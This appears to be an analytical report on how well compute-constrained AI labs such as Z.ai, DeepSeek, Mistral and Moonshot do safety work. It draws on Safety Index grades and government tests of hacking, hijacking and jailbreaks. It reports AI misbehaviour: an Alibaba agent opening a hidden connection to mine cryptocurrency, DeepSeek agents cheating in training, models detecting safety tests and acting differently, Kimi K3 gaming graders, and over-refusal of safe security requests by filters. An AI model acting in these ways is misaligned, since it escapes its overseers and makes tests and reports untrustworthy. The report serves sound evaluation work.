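Embraer had little choice about safety testing, because an airline normally can't fly a plane commercially unless its country's aviation authority has certified the design. Certification requires the manufacturer to show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the plane meets detailed standards. Brazil developed its own certification body and worked with American regulators. The Bandeirante received American certification in 1978, the year the United States deregulated its airlines and demand for small commuter planes grew. Embraer later became one of the world's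 leading makers of regional jets.

Embraer's case strongly supports the view that companies do the safety work someone demands. The company was short of money for much of its early history, but skipping certification would have lost it its most important markets. It saved money instead by making fewer kinds of planes and fewer of the parts itself.

Certification didn't prevent every accident, because a required test protects the public only against the failures it can detect. In 1991, an Embraer Brasilia crashed in Georgia, killing all 23 people on board, after a fault in the system that controlled one of its propellers. American investigators criticized both the supplier's design and the regulator that had approved it.

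AI labs face nothing comparable in most countries. Even the EU's rules for models with systemic risk don't generally require a regulator's approval before release. An open-weight developer can also reach users in a country without selling anything to them.

### New nuclear states

Political scientists have had a similar argument about countries that acquire nuclear weapons late. Scott Sagan argued in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994) that some new nuclear states would lack the money and organizations needed for good safety devices and safe bomb designs. In Iraq, for example, United Nations inspectors found a design after the 1991 Gulf War that used so much high explosive that they feared the bomb might go off if dropped. Secrecy can make the problem worse because fewer outsiders can question the design.

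Jordan Seng replied in *Less Is More* (1997) that a small arsenal is easier to control. The United States and the Soviet Union needed elaborate electronic locks because they had thousands of weapons spread across many bases, ships and aircraft. A country with a dozen bombs can keep them in a few places, store them in pieces and let only a few trusted people handle them. It can therefore do without some of the devices a large nuclear power needs.

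Seng's argument works best in peacetime. A government that fears an attack on its weapons has reason to assemble them, move them and give more people the authority to use them, and then it loses much of the advantage of being small. Simple procedures also can't make up for a bomb design that can explode if someone drops it.

The same reasoning could apply to a small AI lab that keeps its models on its own servers. It has fewer products and employees than OpenAI, so it may more easily see how people are using a model and fix problems. But a lab loses this advantage when it publishes a model's weights.

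## What these labs have published about safety

AI companies describe their safety work in model reports, research papers and published rules. The fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, compares disclosures from nine of them, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

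Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, mainly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators.

The institute chose companies by their leaderboard rankings in April, their continued investment and their region. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The Index leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, so it covers only two of the four Chinese start-ups.

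### The grades

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
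| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, so even Anthropic's score is a C+. Z.ai came fifth, just ahead of Alibaba, and DeepSeek and Mistral took the last two places. xAI, which has plenty of compute, finished below Z.ai. Since the previous edition, from the winter of 2025, Z.ai's overall grade has fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F.

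Z.ai's best grade was a C- for current harms, a category that covers outside safety test results, privacy, labels on AI-generated content, safety incidents and military work. That is well above Meta's D-, but the grades rest on different evidence. The institute had no results for Meta's latest model from any of the four safety test sets it used, and one reviewer cited a jury's finding that Meta had endangered children, which cost the company $375 million. Z.ai's only listed incident was a complaint from a Chinese government center that its chatbot collected more information than users had authorized.

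Z.ai got an F in risk assessment, which covers what a company does to find dangers in its models. A model can behave fairly well in tests run by others even if its developer has published almost nothing about its own testing.

Reviewers also disagreed more than the letter grades show. Z.ai's six grades convert to 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.0, which average 0.57, yet its overall score is 0.88. The institute averages the reviewers' marks before converting them to letters, and rounding in the three domains where Z.ai scored above an F can't account for a gap that large. Some reviewers must therefore have given Z.ai better than an F in domains where its average was an F. On governance, for example, some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

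Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. Most of the score therefore depends on what companies have written about their procedures, plans and research, and much less on how their models behave.

### Dangerous capabilities

The evidence sheets behind the grades show large differences between the labs. OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions, on designing DNA sequences and on attacking simulated networks. It also gave early versions to outside testers, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists look for ways Claude Opus 4.7 could help someone make a weapon.

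The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3 for biological or chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, deception by the model or manipulation of users. It also found no mention of outside experts testing either model before release. None of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had a public program that pays people to report safety flaws.

Z.ai published one relevant number for GLM-5, a score of 43.2% on the CyberGym security test. The institute didn't count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's abilities. Yet Anthropic used the same test to assess the hacking risk from Opus 4.7.

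The companies differed in what they did with the result. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its earlier models, had a British government institute test it separately and reached a conclusion about the risk. Z.ai already had a score and could have started the same process by stating what result would worry it and what it would do then. That would have taken staff time but little extra compute.

The leaders' records have gaps too. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm, although Anthropic had run one on an earlier model. The institute also found no company that had commissioned outside experts to check its internal safety evaluations. OpenAI said outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had been using it widely.

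The institute counted publications from 2023 to May 2026 that could help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as research on what happens inside a model or on testing for dangerous capabilities. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and four from Alibaba. It found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral or xAI. The count leaves out model reports and papers on hallucination (when a model makes things up), so these four companies may still have published work related to safety.

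### What Z.ai said in the survey

Five companies returned the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI didn't, and this was the first time xAI hadn't responded. Z.ai's answers are therefore the best available account of safety work that a compute-constrained lab says it does but hasn't published.

Z.ai said it had a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety. They try to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and build classifiers that detect harmful requests. The company also said it has a formal process for managing risks from models its own employees use. The process covers hacking, automated AI research and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Its requirements are less strict than those for public releases.

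According to the answers quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai logs everything employees send to its models and everything the models produce, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. It checks all these exchanges for abnormal activity, and an automated system can edit or regenerate suspicious outputs as they appear. Z.ai also agreed that people should be able to understand a model's written reasoning, and that developers should be careful about training that might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

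Z.ai may also have prepared for emergencies. The evidence sheet for Alibaba includes survey answers about a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, at least one live drill in the past year and the ability to return to an older model worldwide within 12 hours. These answers probably belong to Z.ai, because Alibaba didn't return the survey and the institute praises Z.ai's incident response elsewhere.

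Nobody outside the company has verified any of this, and the answers describe procedures without showing how well they work. Z.ai did admit that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, that it had only an internal strategy for existential risk and no public one, and that the field still had many uncertainties. These admissions make it less likely that Z.ai only told the institute what it wanted to hear.

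The institute's reviewers called Z.ai's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. But they gave the company some credit for its safety team, so the survey helped its grade even though it confirmed that Z.ai hadn't done some of the work.

### Release by release

DeepSeek has published more about the safety of R1 than about the safety of V4, its much stronger successor. The first version of the R1 paper, posted in January 2025, mentioned safety training but gave no results from safety tests. The version Nature published that September came with a detailed safety report, which DeepSeek added during peer review.

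DeepSeek tested R1's safety with public benchmarks and its own questions, in many languages and against jailbreaks. It judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Safety was better with the filter DeepSeek runs on its own service, but downloaded copies of R1 don't include that filter. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further training could weaken R1's protections. V4's technical report, by contrast, lists no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

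Moonshot published some safety tests in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. It compared K2 with open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, using software that automatically generates attacks. The attacks covered harmful content, privacy and security, and some used prompt injection, the technique used to hijack agents. The tests measured how often a model gave an unsafe answer, not how dangerous its abilities were.

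Z.ai and DeepSeek have disclosed more since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. Z.ai decided in August to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, which implies that it had assessed the model's hacking abilities. DeepSeek disclosed in its September report on V4.1-Flash that its agents had cheated during training.

The reviewers gave Alibaba credit for disclosing and dealing with a problem with an agent it was training. The agent had opened a hidden connection from the company's cloud to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the researchers described the episode in a paper. DeepSeek's September report could help its next grade in the same way.

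The table combines these documents with the evidence from the Future of Life Institute. "None found" means that the institute's search turned up nothing.

| Kind of safety work | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with content rules | Results go to the regulator | Results go to the regulator | Not assessed |
| Safeguards against misuse | Test results for R1, but no refusal tests listed for V4 | Jailbreak prevention and classifiers, described in the survey | No protection against tampering with open weights |
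| Security of agents against hijacking | Not assessed, though the V4.1-Flash report covers containing agents in training | Not assessed, though the survey describes monitoring of internal use | Not assessed |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | None found for V4, and hacking scores for V4.1-Flash | A hacking score for GLM-5, and delayed weights for GLM-5.3 | None found |
| Long-term work | No safety framework or research papers found | No safety framework or research papers found, but an internal strategy by its own account | No safety framework or research papers found |

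Mistral's column has the fewest entries, and its record on long-term work is no better than DeepSeek's. Mistral isn't the only lab without protection against tampering, since the institute found none in DeepSeek's or Z.ai's open weights either.

There is little evidence about safety hiring beyond Z.ai's figure for the size of one team.

### Promises and what followed

Z.ai and Mistral haven't kept a promise to publish safety frameworks. In May 2024, both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework explaining how they would do this. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute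 had found no framework from either company.

DeepSeek made a looser promise when it signed the AI Safety Commitments, a Chinese pledge issued in December 2024 by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the text closely resembled the Seoul commitments and sometimes used identical language. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe threats and to be open about what the models can and can't do.

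The Seoul commitments, however, center on red lines and on what a company will do if it crosses one. The Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure protection more fully and include a promise to take suitable precautions with open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to strengthen the economy and was still dealing with the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

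As a result, it is harder to say whether DeepSeek has broken its commitments. The Chinese commitments call for companies to appoint a safety lead, assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", disclose their safety measures and give clear information about a model's abilities and limitations. DeepSeek does well on the last point, since its V4 report explains where the model trails its rivals and where its recall gets worse. But the institute found no public sign that DeepSeek had assessed V4 for dangerous misuse.

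China Media Project doubts that "safety" means the same thing in the two sets of commitments. Ten of the 17 Chinese signatories had contributed to the national standard that puts political content first, so they probably had political content partly in mind. This is a good reason not to treat similar wording as agreement, but it doesn't show that the pledge is only about politics, because the text separately mentions the abuse of frontier AI.

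A pledge can also shape later regulation, even if companies do little about it at first. The same Chinese industry alliance produced recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, formed the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that has signed a pledge may therefore expect some of it to become law.

The leading labs have published safety frameworks but have since weakened them. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development or deployment on hold if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the second, it said its response "may" involve a pause, and the latest version contains no such commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also retreated from promises to stop. Outsiders can follow these changes because the companies published each version,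 while Z.ai may have changed its internal rules just as much without outsiders knowing.

### What a lab's silence shows

How much we can infer from silence depends on how often labs publish the tests they run. Let p be the chance, before looking at a lab's publications, that it tests for dangerous capabilities, and let r be the chance that a lab that does so publishes something about it. If the lab has published nothing, the chance that it tests anyway is:

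p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance a lab runs safety tests. If labs that test publish their results 80% of the time, finding nothing published lowers that chance to about 17%. If they publish only 20% of the time, it lowers the chance to just 44%. A blank entry is therefore stronger evidence of no testing for a company that usually publishes its safety work than for one that usually doesn't.

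Chinese labs have less reason to publish such work. They send their content tests to a regulator, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that they may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what Chinese regulators expect. But DeepSeek explained V4's design and training in great detail and had already published safety results for R1, so its silence about V4's dangerous capabilities is more significant than it would be from a company that publishes nothing technical.

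Some safety work has to be public. Outsiders can't hold a company to a safety framework they can't see, so the lack of a published one from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral is a real gap, whatever rules they have internally. A program that rewards people for finding flaws also has to be public if outsiders are to take part. But a lab can test for biological or hacking risks without outsiders knowing, and it may have good reason not to publish details that would help an attacker.

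DeepSeek has acted on a safety problem without publishing anything about it. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a DeepSeek database containing more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek listed no security contact, so the researchers messaged every address they could find or guess. Someone closed the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied.

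The institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing can therefore get the same grade in the Index as one that doesn't test at all.

The choice of indicators also favors a particular idea of safety. Dangerous capabilities and long-term risks take up most of three domains. None of the 37 indicators covers whether a company has published work on protecting its agents from hijacking, although one of the outside tests used for the current-harms grade measures this protection. No indicator gives credit for the thousands of content questions that Chinese labs have to test their models on. Two more indicators cover whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement organized by the institute that called for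 a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The institute did try to be fair to Chinese companies. It gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese law and included a Chinese AI researcher, Yi Zeng, on the panel. It recorded a "yes" for all three Chinese companies on labeling AI-generated content, citing the national standard that requires the labels. Publishing weights hurts a company's record on protecting safeguards but helps its record on privacy, because users can run the model on their own machines.

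Mistral would have to defend itself differently, since it signed a promise to publish and works under European rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that customers are responsible for how they use its models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said of armed forces, which together with other defense customers provide 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue. This may be reasonable for a supplier dealing with an elected government, but it works less well for open weights, because Mistral can't know who has downloaded them.

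Publication can also make a company look more careful than it is. xAI has a safety framework with numerical limits, which helped it get a D for frameworks, above Z.ai's D-. But the Future of Life Institute found that the document doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model, and that it allows xAI to proceed if the expected benefits outweigh a risk found in its tests. One reviewer called the limits "effectively non-binding."

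## What outside tests of their models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American and Chinese AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards against misuse. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

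| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
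| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. A model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 1 point in mathematics, 14 points on SWE-bench Verified and 38 points on PortBench.

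The mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. Comparing the two software tests is more informative, because the SWE-bench problems are public and models may have been trained on them or close copies. But PortBench may also be harder. Opus 4.8 scores 26 points lower on it than on SWE-bench, so a big drop isn't unique to Chinese models.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also seems to have overestimated V4-Pro, which it put three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance.

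CAISI is part of a government that is trying to keep China behind in AI, so it has its own interests. When it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates." Still, CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment are favorable to Z.ai.

### Hijacking, hacking and biology

CAISI's most favorable finding about GLM-5.2 was that no attack in its tests hijacked the model. CAISI had each model work as an agent in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It drew on 31 publicly available attacks and used whichever worked best against each model.

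CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was narrower than the first because it used only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions.

DeepSeek's models had done much worse in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. GLM-5.2 shows that a compute-constrained lab can produce an agent fairly resistant to hijacking, but not that all such labs now do.

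In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how openly malicious they were. It refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote with a clearly stated harmful or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, which ask an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

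Those ten tasks look like ordinary security research, and refusing all of it would make the model less useful to defenders. The results suggest that GLM-5.2 has learned to react to stated bad intentions, but an attacker has no reason to state them.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI keeps the questions secret. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to answer rather than accuracy.

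### Kimi K3 and its successor

CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a week after its release and shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the low exploit score that led to the argument about distillation from Claude. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same test.

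ExploitBench gives partial credit for the stages that lead up to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. K3 did not manage to run such code in any of the 41 tasks, so its whole score came from the earlier stages. The leading American models succeeded in an average of 20 tasks.

K3 came closer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier. The most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven runs out of ten.

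One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and an attacker can run the model again if it fails. But the network is easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its designers deliberately left a way through.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks at any point in these tests. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, partly because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They didn't report on biology or hijacking, so we can conclude little about K3's other safeguards from the finding that it allows offensive hacking.

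Moonshot appears to have taken the concern seriously. In October it announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the model's weights in November.

On December 8, UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the Kimi model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

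Moonshot's announcement may still be accurate, because a comparison with Mythos 5 can't show how well K3.1 Pro would have done without the reduction. But whatever Moonshot removed, K3.1 Pro was still about as good at these attacks as the best closed models had been in June. The July finding that K3 was far behind was therefore a poor guide to how capable downloadable models would be by the end of the year.

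Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai itself tested on ExploitBench.

### American models with and without their filters

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It accessed the American models through cloud services, using versions without filters to measure ability and the public versions to measure safeguards. The safeguard tests therefore compared filtered American models with unfiltered Chinese ones.

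This is the right comparison for someone worried about what an attacker can get, but it is less useful for judging how carefully each company trained its model. Z.ai says it has classifiers for harmful requests, but CAISI didn't test the company's own service and warns that results there could differ.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the filters matter. The researchers gave ten models three separate requests for each of 430 software flaws: explain the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and turn it into an attack. Three security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and 157 low-risk demonstrations as safe, and the remaining 703 requests as risky.

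GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash refused five. Of the seven closed American models, five refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, including all the low-risk demonstrations.

The main measure in *CyberDualEval* is:

refusal quality = share of safe requests helped with + share of risky requests refused − 1

GLM-5.3 scored 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refused everything would. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. A crude rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else would score 0.733, so even the best American model was no better than that rule at distinguishing levels of risk.

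Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from filters or automatic switches to another model, and 28 came from the models themselves. A filter often acts before the model has done anything, so we can't tell from this count what the models would have done without filters.

In CAISI's ability tests, the American models had no filters but kept all the refusals they had learned in training. Opus 4.8 still scored 38% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 57%, so their training evidently didn't stop them from developing exploits. For this kind of request, then, GLM-5.2 probably isn't much more permissive than the American models would be without their filters. It's unclear whether the same is true of biology, because CAISI tested the American models there only with filters on.

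Users still get very different results from the open-weight and closed models. On the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, the three open-weight models succeeded 59% to 64% of the time. Two closed models with looser filters, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded 22% and 41% of the time, and the other five closed models never succeeded.

The strict filters can also block defensive work, so a lab whose models refuse less will sometimes help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face switched to open-weight models because it couldn't get leading closed models to help with important parts of its response.

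### Other tests of misuse and code

Outside tests of how well the labs' models resist jailbreaks have had mixed results. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The problem seems to have lasted, since Neo Research, a Singapore AI safety testing lab, found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted the same jailbreak.

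MiniMax's M2 model resisted jailbreaks better than OpenAI's GPT in a test by the company Holistic AI, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. In the same test, some jailbreaks worked on models from Moonshot and Alibaba more than 70% of the time. This is one vendor's result on a model from late 2025, but if it holds up, a shortage of chips didn't prevent MiniMax from training M2 to resist jailbreaks well.

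Mistral's models have had much less testing of this kind. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared how four models respond to harmful requests in several languages, and Mistral's model refused least often when the whole prompt was in English. Putting part of the prompt into Spanish raised its refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points. An English-only test could therefore overstate or understate how often the model refuses, even though a French company's model might be expected to behave consistently across European languages.

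The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder write code with more security flaws when the user appears to work for the US government, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Qwen3-Coder did worst, and that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. Alibaba has far more money and computing capacity than the start-ups that made the other three models, so the pattern, if real, isn't strongest where compute is scarcest.

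### Tests of content, and tests in China

Chinese labs' models follow their government's line on politics, but how closely depends on the language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This pattern would fit with Moonshot concentrating on the users its regulator cares about.

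Content rules can also interfere with ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese companies on financial questions. These models refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts, but the models from elsewhere never refused. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

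The same study found that a model's refusals can change with the service that runs it, so a refusal rate for "Kimi" or "GLM" is incomplete without the name of the service.

On broader content, whether Chinese or American models look safer can depend on whether the test applies deliberate pressure. In *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in education, Chinese models scored 95% to nearly 100% on refusing inappropriate requests, while American models scored 40% to 50%. Some categories are specific to a region, so part of this advantage may come from training on Chinese rules. When the test applied deliberate pressure, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

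China's CAICT has tested models for more than political content. In July 2025, it published safety ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, four from Z.ai and nine from Alibaba. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

CAICT didn't name the two high-risk models. But it rated only four of the 15 models below medium risk, so at least two of the six models from DeepSeek and Z.ai must have been rated medium or high.

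CAICT also found that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of its written reasoning touched on sensitive subjects, which a filter that checks only the final answer would miss.

Researchers at Peking University found a different flaw in R1. Certain short, harmless prompts could make it reason endlessly. For a company short of chips, this is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because a few such prompts could tie up capacity that paying users need.

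### How the kinds of safety work compare

Across these tests, the labs' models do best where a regulator checks the content or where the request is openly malicious, although DeepSeek's models handle malicious requests poorly when a jailbreak is used. Security against hijacking varies a lot, from poor in DeepSeek's 2025 models to good in GLM-5.2. The clearest weakness is in handling requests that could help either a defender or an attacker. The newest open-weight models hardly ever refuse these requests and are now very capable.

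The government institutes have done some of the labs' dangerous-capability testing for them. They published their K3 results just before the model's weights were released and their K3.1 Pro results after that model's weights were out. They have also focused on hacking. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured refusals, not whether the model knows enough to help someone build a weapon.

Outside tests cannot assess a company's long-term research or emergency plans. The closest substitute is a test that gives a model an incentive to misbehave, but these tests also have a problem.

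### Models that notice they are being tested

Neo Research used a version of Anthropic's test for misaligned behavior, which places a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Neo Research measured how often each model recognized the situation as a test and adjusted its response. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 did this 60% of the time, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 did it most often, at nearly 80%.

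V4-Pro's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized the test. Neo Research thinks it wasn't capable enough to act on this consistently, so its low score doesn't count in DeepSeek's favor. If Neo Research is right, the problem will grow as the labs' models improve.

More realistic tests help only partly. After UK AISI improved its set-up, models could no longer reliably tell from their surroundings whether they were in a test. But when asked, they could still use the nature of the task to distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work.

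Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves safely in a share s of test cases, notices the test in a share a of them, and always behaves safely when it notices. Its rate of safe behavior when it doesn't notice is then:

(s − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose each model behaved safely in 90% of test cases. Without awareness of testing, that rate could fall to 88% at V4-Pro's rate of noticing tests, 84% at GLM-5.1's, 75% at Kimi K2.6's and 50% at Claude Opus 4.5's. This is a worst case, because a model that notices a test might have behaved well anyway. Neo Research's scores also come from one kind of scenario and may not carry over to refusals or hijacking. But the example shows that awareness of testing casts at least as much doubt on good results for American models as on those for Chinese ones.

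Bad results are more trustworthy than good ones, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching is unlikely to refuse more when it thinks nobody is. GLM-5.3's complete lack of refusals in *CyberDualEval* is therefore more reliable evidence than GLM-5.2's good record on openly malicious requests.

A model might hide what it can do, in which case the hacking scores are too low. Kimi K3 seems to do the opposite and try to score well, which could make its scores too high. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, examined records of 2,544 attempts at biology tasks. It found that the model constantly reasoned about a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and tried to work out what answer the test's author wanted. On most of these tasks the model performed at about the level of Opus 4.6, well below what its coding scores would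 suggest.

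## Whether compute scarcity causes thin safety work

Compute-constrained labs publish less safety work than OpenAI or Anthropic, and outside testers have found gaps in what their models refuse. This doesn't prove that a chip shortage is the cause. If it is, the missing safety work should mostly be the kind that uses a lot of compute, and developers with more compute should do more of it.

### What each kind of safety work costs

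Content tests use almost no compute. China's national standard requires at least 2,000 questions. If each question and answer took 5,000 tokens, a full round would use 10 million tokens, which would cost $150 even at the $15 per million that Moonshot charged for K3's output. The main expense is the staff who write new questions every month and deal with the regulator.

Basic refusal training is also cheap. A million examples would contain only about 0.03% as many tokens as V4-Pro's main training run. Denain and Wu's figures imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million a year on final training runs, and 0.03% of that is about $8,000. Filters cost more because they run on every request. A filter with half a billion parameters, reading everything that passes through a model with 49 billion active parameters, adds about 1% to the computation. At the rate Z.ai was selling model access in the first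 half of 2026, that would cost roughly $1.9 million a year.

The compute for tests of hacking ability is cheap. AISI's short tasks and its runs on The Last Ones used at most 1.9 billion tokens for each open model. At the advertised prices AISI used for its range runs, those tokens would cost about $860 with GLM-5.2 and $22 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Tests of hijacking, such as CAISI's simulated office, should cost about as little to run.

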